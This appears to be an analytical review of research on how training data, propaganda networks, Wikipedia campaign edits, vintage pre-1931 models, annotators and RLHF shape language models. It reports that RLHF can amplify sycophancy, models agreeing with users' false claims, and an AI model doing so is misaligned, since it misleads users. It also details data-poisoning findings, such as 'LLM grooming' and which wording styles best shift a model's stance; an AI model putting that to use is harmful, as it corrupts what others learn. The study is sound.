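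The subject of an article mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. A student's review of the local diner would thus be much less likely to pass the filter than her equally well-written column on the election.

The filter did not favour accurate reporting. It gave similar scores to about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. A classifier of this kind will therefore tend to admit propaganda written in the style of a newspaper.

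These findings concern only the data, since Gururangan and colleagues trained no language model on the filtered text. How much a difference of 3 points matters depends on where a developer sets the threshold. They cite another researcher's finding that heavy filtering with the same classifier made models worse at later tasks, which gives a developer a commercial reason not to filter too strictly.

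Developers can also filter text by who published it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open language model whose developers list web domains to filter, including sites sanctioned under EU law and a large group of pro-Russian sites known as the Pravda network. They also filter Russian-language text by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses all but the official view of some subjects, such as the war in Ukraine and the rights of gay people.

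Excluding a list of domains misses state media's wording once other sites have copied it, as they had in China's case. Filtering by topic addresses this weakness, but it can also discard what the Russian government's critics have written in Russian. A developer who works from a sanctions list lets another institution, in this case the EU, make part of the selection.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network's websites publish more than three million pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages. According to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the sites were so hard for people to use that the network seemed to be writing mainly for machines. The project, which studies disinformation, called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", meaning mass-producing false stories online to influence what language models say. In March 2025 NewsGuard,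 a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

An article could get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model may have learned it in training, in which case it remains in the parameters until further training changes them. Or the chatbot may have searched the web after receiving the question. The software then adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model can repeat a claim that was not in its training data. Blocking the site from the search results would immediately stop the article from getting in the second way.

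Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's conclusion. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to reject it. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions several times each, from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site.

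Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Fourteen references came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from questions modelled on particular Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims, which reputable outlets had covered, produced almost none. If grooming had worked, the researchers argue, references to Pravda should have appeared in answers to many kinds of question.

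This is good evidence that the network had not changed chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist who wants to be quoted has reason to choose topics that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void on purpose, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research that found hostile states may be targeting such gaps. An article in Lawfare attributes some false answers to data voids and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots.

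The study also provides little evidence about training. *Additional methodological details* (2025), an appendix, explains that all four chatbots could search the web and decided when to do so, so an answer that links to a Pravda page most likely got its material from a search. A more informative test would ask the same questions with search switched off, or check whether models can complete phrases typical of the network, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

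Later counts differ widely, mainly because researchers chose different questions. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites for disinformation risk, commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics where it had shown data voids existed. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that about 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. By contrast, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that chatbots cited the Pravda network in response to only two of the 30 questions the German broadcaster NDR asked them, although the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years.

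The largest of these studies used questions about an election, and its results don't fit the data-void explanation well. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Such citations appeared most often on well-documented topics. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told the reader that a source belonged to a state.

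Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources, because the share of hostile sources did not rise before the vote. The language of the question matters, as it did in the study by Waight and colleagues. But this finding concerns how the assistants search when they answer a question, and they could cite different sources tomorrow without any change to the models.

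### Wikipedia edits by campaigners

Nearly all developers train on Wikipedia, so it is an obvious place for anyone who wants to influence training. Developers often give it extra weight, and GPT-3's quality filter used it as a standard for judging other text. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits made to 115 articles by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that includes Gnauck. The edits added sourced passages about animal welfare, for example on a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens.

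The researchers gave a small Llama model a short round of extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 118 of the edited passages. They fine-tuned a second copy on 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They then measured each copy's perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. On text about animal welfare, perplexity was 11.9 for the original model, 8.4 for the copy trained on the edits and 12.4 for the copy trained on random passages.

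This result concerns a trained model, but it shows less than the paper claims. Training on a topic usually makes a model better at predicting text on that topic, and the researchers made no comparison with animal-welfare text by other writers. The abstract says the test text was held out from training, but the methods section mentions only the two sets of passages used for fine-tuning. If the researchers tested on those, part of the improvement is memorisation.

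Two further tests measured which passages most affected a model's predictions. The first used 36 edited sections and 36 other sections from the same articles. It compared how training on each section would change the parameters of a larger Llama model with how training on a given question would change them. For questions about animal welfare, the edited sections made up 68% of the five closest matches, against 52% for other questions about the same companies. The second test traced influence through the small model's fine-tuning and ranked all 236 passages. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions were edits. Neither test shows that the Llama models had seen the edits in their original training, and Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says.

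### Wording that transmits a position

*Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, found that the perplexity test mixes up whether a model has become used to the vocabulary of animal welfare and whether it has adopted the position. The differences in perplexity almost vanished between passages with nearly the same vocabulary.

They therefore wrote 50 questions, each with a pro-animal answer and an answer that acknowledges the concern but reaches another conclusion. The two answers share most of their words about animal welfare. The score is

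average log P(pro-animal answer) − average log P(other answer),

where each average is taken over the tokens of the answer. A positive score means that the model finds the pro-animal answer more probable.

Brazilek and Dunn tested ten features of style using pairs of short passages that differed in one feature. In one pair, about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, one passage uses the terms "moral duty" and "cruelty", while the other refers to a protocol and contamination risk. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another on 100 without it. In the small Llama model, copies trained on moral vocabulary, confident claims, emotional words and four other features scored higher than the copies trained without them. Hedging and concrete sensory description lowered the score, and a first-person viewpoint made no clear difference. In Mistral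 7B, a model about seven times as large, nine of the ten effects had the same direction, but only six were statistically significant. The effect of confident claims fell from 0.192 in Llama to 0.013 in Mistral.

Before any fine-tuning, the small model already preferred the pro-animal answer to 48 of the 50 questions, with an average score of 0.774. Training on passages with emotional words reduced the score to 0.656, and training on the versions without them reduced it to 0.485. Most of the advocacy that looked effective when versions were compared therefore still weakened the model's pro-animal position, but by less than the alternative did. Only three features, including moral vocabulary, raised the score above its starting point.

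If the pattern also holds in pretraining, it puts careful writers at a disadvantage. Scientists hedge and Wikipedia asks its editors for a neutral tone, while a campaign or a ministry can assert its position flatly and repeat it. The Wikipedia study found that the most influential edits contained specific dates and commitments, while brief position statements ranked low. This does not necessarily contradict the pattern, because the study measured which text helps a model predict, and specific facts help with that whether or not they change the model's position. Nobody has shown that either effect persists when a commercial model is pretrained on trillions of tokens, and Brazilek and Dunn say that no method within an academic budget can currently test this directly.

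## Models trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931

Campaigners' edits and quality filters change only part of a model's training text. Vintage models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date, come closer to an experiment that changes the whole society that produced the text. English-speaking countries in 1930 had different laws, newspapers, professions and schools from today's, but rivers and arithmetic were the same. If social structure determines a model's concepts, a vintage model should differ from a modern one on almost every subject. If capable models instead converge because they model the same world, the two should differ mainly on later events and matters of convention.

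### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because of copyright law, to stay within the American public domain.

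Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of Talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Talkie did worse on average in standard tests. It came close to its twin in language understanding and numeracy but fell clearly behind on tests of knowledge. Some of those questions make no sense from the standpoint of 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. They suspect the rest comes from errors in the scanned text and from the subjects the older sources cover. Only the choice of subjects would reflect a difference between society then and now.

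The researchers also tested vintage models on Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. They showed the models a few example programs and asked them to write new ones. The models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, though a one-character change is weak evidence for that.

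### Measuring surprise at later events

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. For post-training, they limited each example answer to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Software discarded any answer that broke the rule. This kept modern vocabulary out of the example answers, although modern models still ranked the candidate answers and wrote some of the questions.

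To check whether the model respects its cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They measured how improbable each model made the description of an event together with its year. For a text x that takes up B bytes, where a byte is about one letter of English,

surprise(x) = −log₂ P(x) / B.

The table gives the averages, in bits per byte, for events before and after each model's own cutoff.

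| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (before post-training) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie (before post-training) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

TypewriterLM's surprisal rises by 0.369 bits per byte. Over a 60-letter description, that adds up to about 22 bits, so the model assigns the description a probability more than four million times lower.

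The modern model, Llama, has the highest ratio in the table, but only 38 of the events fall after its cutoff, so the ratio is not very informative. Comparing the models' scores by decade is more useful. Llama's surprise stays roughly level from 1700 onwards and even falls slightly for recent periods, while the vintage models' surprise begins to climb around their cutoffs. Levine and colleagues had found a similar climb for talkie using nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature.

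A text may score high partly because its words are unfamiliar, so a high score does not show that the model treats the text as false. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured the effect of unfamiliar words separately by putting older and newer vocabulary into matching sentences. The models were trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. In the largest one, words from after 1918 scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than words of the period, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show.

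Luo and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models could explain 1,744 of the events and say when they happened. Talkie's chat version gave the right year and some other correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions did so for 6.2%. If a model can describe so few events from before its cutoff, its failure to describe later ones is weak evidence that it learned nothing about them.

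### A Chinese model and the court's records

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, the conventional start of modern history in China. The available collections carry no publication dates, so Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection effectively ended in 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model the reign names up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next one, which came after the cutoff.

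For the second attempt, Liu used a modern language model to date the books from their titles, categories and the first characters of their text, and trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 of them. Liu then measured how poorly this model predicted the text of year-by-year histories compiled after 1840, and divided that score by a modern model's score on the same passages. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four modern general-purpose models, the same calculation gave about 1.00.

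However, the quotient rose gradually rather than jumping at 1840, from 0.88 for events of the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s. This is partly because the Qing court compiled the official record of a reign only after it had ended. It did not compile the record of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856, so a collection that stops at 1840 has little of the official record of its last twenty years. In a set of smaller models, Liu added the later court records and some other books from 1841 to 1911, which made up 2.7% of the text. The ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16, and the models with and without the additions began to differ for events of the 1820s, where the new records begin. The court's timetable for compiling records visibly affected what the model could predict. This is good evidence that institutions influence models through the supply of text, but it concerns only which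 events the model had material on, not its categories.

### Answering as a writer of the period

Standard tests cover what people today consider worth knowing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions whose answers come from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context. One asks how a particular Indian nationalist historian would have described, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's book says that Indians themselves introduced it. A wrong option, from an 1882 colonial government report, gives Macaulay the decisive role. A model trained on the period's text can learn both accounts, so even training on text from an entirely different society does not give a model a single set of beliefs.

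Underwood and colleagues tested talkie and its twin on the benchmark by checking which of several answers each model made most probable. Talkie chose correctly on 44.0% of questions about knowledge and inference, and the twin on 34.1%. On filling gaps in a passage, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. The twin scores higher than talkie on modern tests of knowledge, but lower on these questions from talkie's own period. The method favours talkie to some extent, since a model trained on the modern web assigns lower probability to old-fashioned wording regardless of its content.

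Results were very different when models had to write their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 out of 100 on knowledge and inference and 71.4 on writing in a given context, while talkie's chat version scored 22.6 and 32.9. A capable modern model can evidently produce much of what people wrote in another society when a user asks for it, though its training text probably includes many old books. The imitation still tends towards caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. Haghighi and colleagues compare it to a tree that a child copies from a friend.

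Vintage models also mix information from different decades. The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* that talkie, when asked about 2026, predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. By 1930 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five. The answer seems to come from much older text, since the training data for "a model from 1930" spans several generations of writers.

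### Race, sex, medicine and physics

The most informative experiment would test whether a model trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931 treats as true the claims that educated people accepted in 1913 or 1930 but reject now. There is no known test of this kind for medicine or physics, and the closest work, on race and sex, is about moral judgments.

In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences for talkie to complete with a verdict and a reason. One is about a wife who takes a paid job even though her husband could support her. The researchers sampled talkie's completions repeatedly and, among the clear and coherent ones, preferred the position it took most often. They then had 121 people guess talkie's verdicts and talk with it, while 119 others did the same with GPT-5.5. On a scale from 1 to 7,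 the talkie group's rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating fell from 5.54 to 5.39.

This measures how talkie affected its users' opinions. The conversations provide a little more evidence about the model itself, because users often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general and then judged particular groups in ways that contradicted it. People in 1930 contradicted themselves in the same way, so talkie may well have learned both views from its training text. Yakura and colleagues warn against reading its answers as the beliefs of people in 1930. Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements. A model that continues an antisemitic article with more antisemitism has predicted the text correctly, so it would take other evidence to show that the model represents the claims as true.

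The closest results for science come from ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Luo and colleagues report that talkie answered 55.8% of the easier set correctly and TypewriterLM 43.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. But most school science questions have the same answers now as in 1913.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) uses 250 passages from 1905 to 1914, on subjects that people now understand differently, to train and test modern models. Writers of the time often explained beri-beri, which results from a lack of vitamin B1, as a fungal disease. One described a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had seen photographs of a world without air. When expert readers were asked to pick the genuine passage out of four, they chose it 56% of the time and the imitation by a specially trained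 GPT-4o mini 30% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested a vintage model on the same subjects and examined its activity with a probe. Beri-beri would suit such a test especially well, since some doctors had traced the disease to a diet of polished rice by 1913. The result would show whether the model followed the more common explanation or the one that fitted the reported cases.

### Leaks, scans and modern judges

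All of these experiments depend on keeping later text out, which has proved very hard. Talkie could describe Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM explained the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the library's catalogue dates to 1789, the year the series began. One medical classic in Liu's collection still contains 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor, and none of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed the contamination known to be in its training text. When talkie came out, outsiders could not search its training text because the developers had not released it, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*.

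Poor transcription weakens the models, and the effect is easy to mistake for a difference between societies. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it also inserts modern facts.

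Even a perfect transcription would contain only what publishers, libraries and universities chose to print and keep, and they favoured educated and well-connected writers. A vintage model may therefore reflect the institutions that published and kept books more than it reflects society as a whole. Underwood and colleagues make the same point about their benchmark, which also draws on published writing.

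Post-training also brings in the influence of modern models. Levine and colleagues made their first example answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie on ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in the numbered lists typical of the modern web. It is unknown whether the ratings also changed what talkie treats as true, so tests of its beliefs should include the version from before post-training.

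### Evidence on determination and convergence

Someone who believes in convergence would expect the near-equal scores in language and numeracy. But two models can give the same answers while arranging their concepts differently, so counting the neighbours that talkie and its twin share would be a more direct comparison. It would also avoid much of the problem of shared sources, since little of the text on modern web pages dates from before 1931. No such comparison seems to have been published.

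Differences between the models are just as hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues used the prose of the 1800s to rewrite 2,048 questions in which a model has to choose the most likely ending to a description of an activity such as cooking or fishing. The rewriting raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%. Some of the apparent difference between models from different periods is therefore due to writing style. The convergence hypothesis is also about capable models, so the errors of a model that can recall only 6% of the events before its cutoff are very weak evidence against it.

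The results fit the weak claim about social structure better than the strong one. Arithmetic seems unaffected by the change of society, and talkie could make a little use of a programming notation that nobody had in the society its texts came from. But a defender of the strong claim can reply that the English-speaking world of 1930 already had wage labour, national states and compulsory schools, so its categories should resemble ours. Comparing TypewriterLM with Lüshi-1840 would be a harder test, because their texts come from societies with different languages, family systems and governments. If the strong claim is right, the two models should group even stones and rivers differently, rather than disagree mainly about ranks and relatives.

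## How annotators and human feedback change concepts and wording

A very large number of people wrote most of a model's pretraining text, and they wrote it for other people to read. Far fewer people supply the labels and ratings, and training on ratings can make the model almost always answer in a way that raters only modestly prefer.

### Learning the annotator along with the task

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, asked whether models pick up the habits of the people who make a dataset. They trained BERT on three datasets whose examples paid annotators had both written and labelled. One of these, OpenBookQA, contains 5,457 multiple-choice science questions written by only 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them.

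When the researchers added the annotator's ID number to each question, BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The number contains no information about science, so it probably helped because annotators differ in how they write questions. BERT could also often tell from the text alone which annotator had written a question. On CommonsenseQA, a dataset about everyday knowledge, it identified the five annotators who wrote the most questions with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

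Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by people whose work was missing from its training data. For five groups of less productive OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random questions. Since some people may write harder questions, the researchers also moved a small share of each top writer's questions into the training data, one writer at a time. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions can't have been inherently hard. The same step changed little in the third dataset, where 380 people had written about 400,000 examples and no small group dominated.

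BERT had partly learned how a few dozen annotators write, so its test scores overstated how good it was at science. It is a small model by current standards, though, and it could learn these annotators' style only because they wrote whole sentences rather than just ticking boxes.

### Who finds a post toxic

Annotators can affect what a category covers even when they only choose a label. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 online posts were, then asked about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did more conservative raters (−0.44). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate the posts as more racist (0.53). The rater's own race mattered less, with Black raters scoring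 the offensiveness of these posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average and White raters at 3.59.

The study also included harmless posts in African American English. The associations for these posts were very weak and in the opposite direction, with people who scored high on racist beliefs rating the posts as more racist. Black and White raters did not differ in how offensive they found these posts. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, although some of those posts contained swearing.

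Most toxicity datasets combine several people's ratings of a post into one label, so the label depends on who rated the post. A model that learns what "toxic" means from these labels has little else to correct it, because drawing the line in the wrong place, unlike getting distances wrong, rarely makes its predictions about other things worse.

Sap and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people who scored low (0.17). The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot study. The evidence that annotators' attitudes affect their labels is much stronger than the evidence that those attitudes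 affect Perspective's scores.

### Recording who rated what

Researchers can trace such effects only if they know who gave each rating, and most datasets leave this out. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to one of 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. They received no guidelines about what makes a reply good.

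The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B gained seven places among people in Africa, a Llama model lost seven in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 lost four in the United States. Some of this is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The subject of the conversation also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well when people raised controversial subjects but poorly when they could talk about anything.

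Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a panel chooses one model for everybody. In the American data, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white people served the whole population at least as well as representative panels did, but left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of comparisons with up to three others.

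Participants agreed more on facts than on values. Asked to rate what they wanted from a model on a 100-point scale, they gave qualities such as factuality and helpfulness average scores between 86 and 89, with fairly little disagreement. The importance of a model sharing their values averaged 54, with answers spread widely above and below. The choice of raters should therefore matter more for an answer about abortion than for one about the capital of France.

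The study shows which existing models people preferred, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from their ratings. Datasets this detailed remain rare, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data to study models adapted to individual users.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

To train an assistant on ratings, a developer usually begins by fitting a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers. The standard formula comes from work by the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

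P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the ideal result of this procedure, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The probability of an answer y becomes

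π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is its probability in the starting model. The developer chooses β, and a large value keeps the assistant close to the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.)

Suppose that answer A calls Pluto a dwarf planet, answer B calls it a planet, and 70% of raters prefer A. The reward gap is then

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the final odds of A against B are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), or about exp(0.85/β).

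| β | Final odds of A against B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

With β = 1, the assistant reproduces the split among the raters, but with β = 0.1, users almost never see the answer that three raters in ten preferred. The calculation reflects Pluto's status only through the raters' opinions. If the developer had hired mostly planetary geologists and 70% of them preferred B, the same training would make the assistant call Pluto a planet.

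Fairly small changes in the group of raters can greatly change how often a model gives an answer. With β = 0.1, the model gives answer A 88% of the time if 55% of raters prefer it, but 12% of the time if 45% do.

The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the 70% exactly and that training reaches the ideal result. In practice, training falls short of the ideal, and the reward model has to guess the scores of answers that nobody has rated. The formula also gives each answer a single score for everyone, so it can't distinguish a group in which 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B from one in which every person chooses A seven times in ten. Only the first group has a minority with a firm view, whose answer is lost.

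### Opinions and political leanings

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found a pattern like the one in the last row of the table. The researchers put questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people than those without it. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which is far more agreement than any ordinary group of raters would show.

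Santurkar and colleagues could not see OpenAI's ratings, so the near-unanimity may have come partly from other stages of training. All nine models also represented some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and those over 65. This was true with and without human feedback, so raters can't be the only cause. The models are several generations old, so the figures show what this training did at the time and aren't a guide to current assistants.

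Reward models trained to favor truthful answers can still be politically biased. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several popular truthfulness datasets. These models tended to lean left. Existing open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones did so more strongly.

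The reward model's left lean may come from datasets that include facts the left accepts more readily, from a style that true answers share with left-leaning text, or from a lean already present in the underlying language models. If the cause is shared style, the reward model has confused style with truth, and better data could separate them. If the cause is facts the left accepts more readily, removing the lean would mean rewarding false answers. A developer can't use the overall political score to tell these cases apart, so they would have to check individual statements.

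### Overused words

The most familiar sign that training has changed a chatbot's wording is its overuse of certain words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The words were much rarer in older abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing, so its training text probably doesn't fully explain the overuse.

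A second paper by Juzek and Ward, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compares two versions of a small Llama model, one from before post-training and one from after. Both versions continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, up from 4.3. The increase therefore came from somewhere in post-training, but post-training includes example answers as well as human preferences, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

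Juzek and Ward tested the preferences of 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants read two abstracts of similar length and content, and 52.4% of the time they chose the one with many of the overused words over the one with few. Even a preference this small could matter, since by the formula for RLHF with β = 0.1, a model equally likely to produce either version before training would produce the one with many overused words 72% of the time afterward.

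However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. Their second analysis accounts for differences between people and between texts, but its significant result shows only that the rate of choosing these versions is above zero. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The experiment's evidence that raters caused the change in the model's vocabulary is much weaker than the evidence, from comparing the two Llama versions, that post-training caused it.

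Two text searches cast doubt on the popular explanation that African raters taught ChatGPT the word "delve". In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern wrote in *The Guardian* that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that workers in Nigeria had passed it on to ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found none in which their 21 words were especially common. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, and less often in Nigeria and Ghana.

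This doesn't quite refute Hern, who compared Nigeria with England and the United States, not with Malaysia. News also differs from business correspondence. But nobody has shown that Nigerian raters preferred the word, or even what share of OpenAI's raters were Nigerian. In Juzek and Ward's first experiment, raters in India slightly disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated it with ChatGPT. The second experiment left the word out for that reason, so it provides no evidence about "delve".

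Ugwuanyi also describes a test in which ChatGPT was asked to rewrite an abstract in Nigerian English. It produced an exaggerated version that borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. A model that had learned its English from Nigerian raters would presumably have done better. The story has still had consequences for Nigerians who learned such words at school. They have complained that readers now mistake their writing for a chatbot's.

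### Agreement with the user

Raters are also more likely to prefer an answer if it matches the user's views. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in existing ratings, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). They also found sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, in several commercial assistants.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on such ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Answers to a question that contains a false belief, such as "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?", can either go along with the belief or correct it. With weak training pressure (a large β), sycophancy increases if the agreeing answers get a higher reward on average. With stronger pressure, the highest rewards count for more, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if the correcting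 answers get a higher reward on average.

On this account, the reward model learns a preference for agreement from the raters, and optimisation strengthens it. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such preferences were common and predicted the direction in which models changed. The paper also derives a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

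Shapira and colleagues add that agreement with false claims barely increases when the starting model is confident of its own answer whatever the user thinks. This depends on β. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim once in 1,000 answers, and 70% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. With β = 1, the trained model agrees about twice in 1,000 answers. With β = 0.1, it agrees 83% of the time. Knowledge from pretraining can therefore survive mild pressure from raters, but in the ideal case strong pressure overrides it, at least in what the model says.

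### Biases in recent reward models

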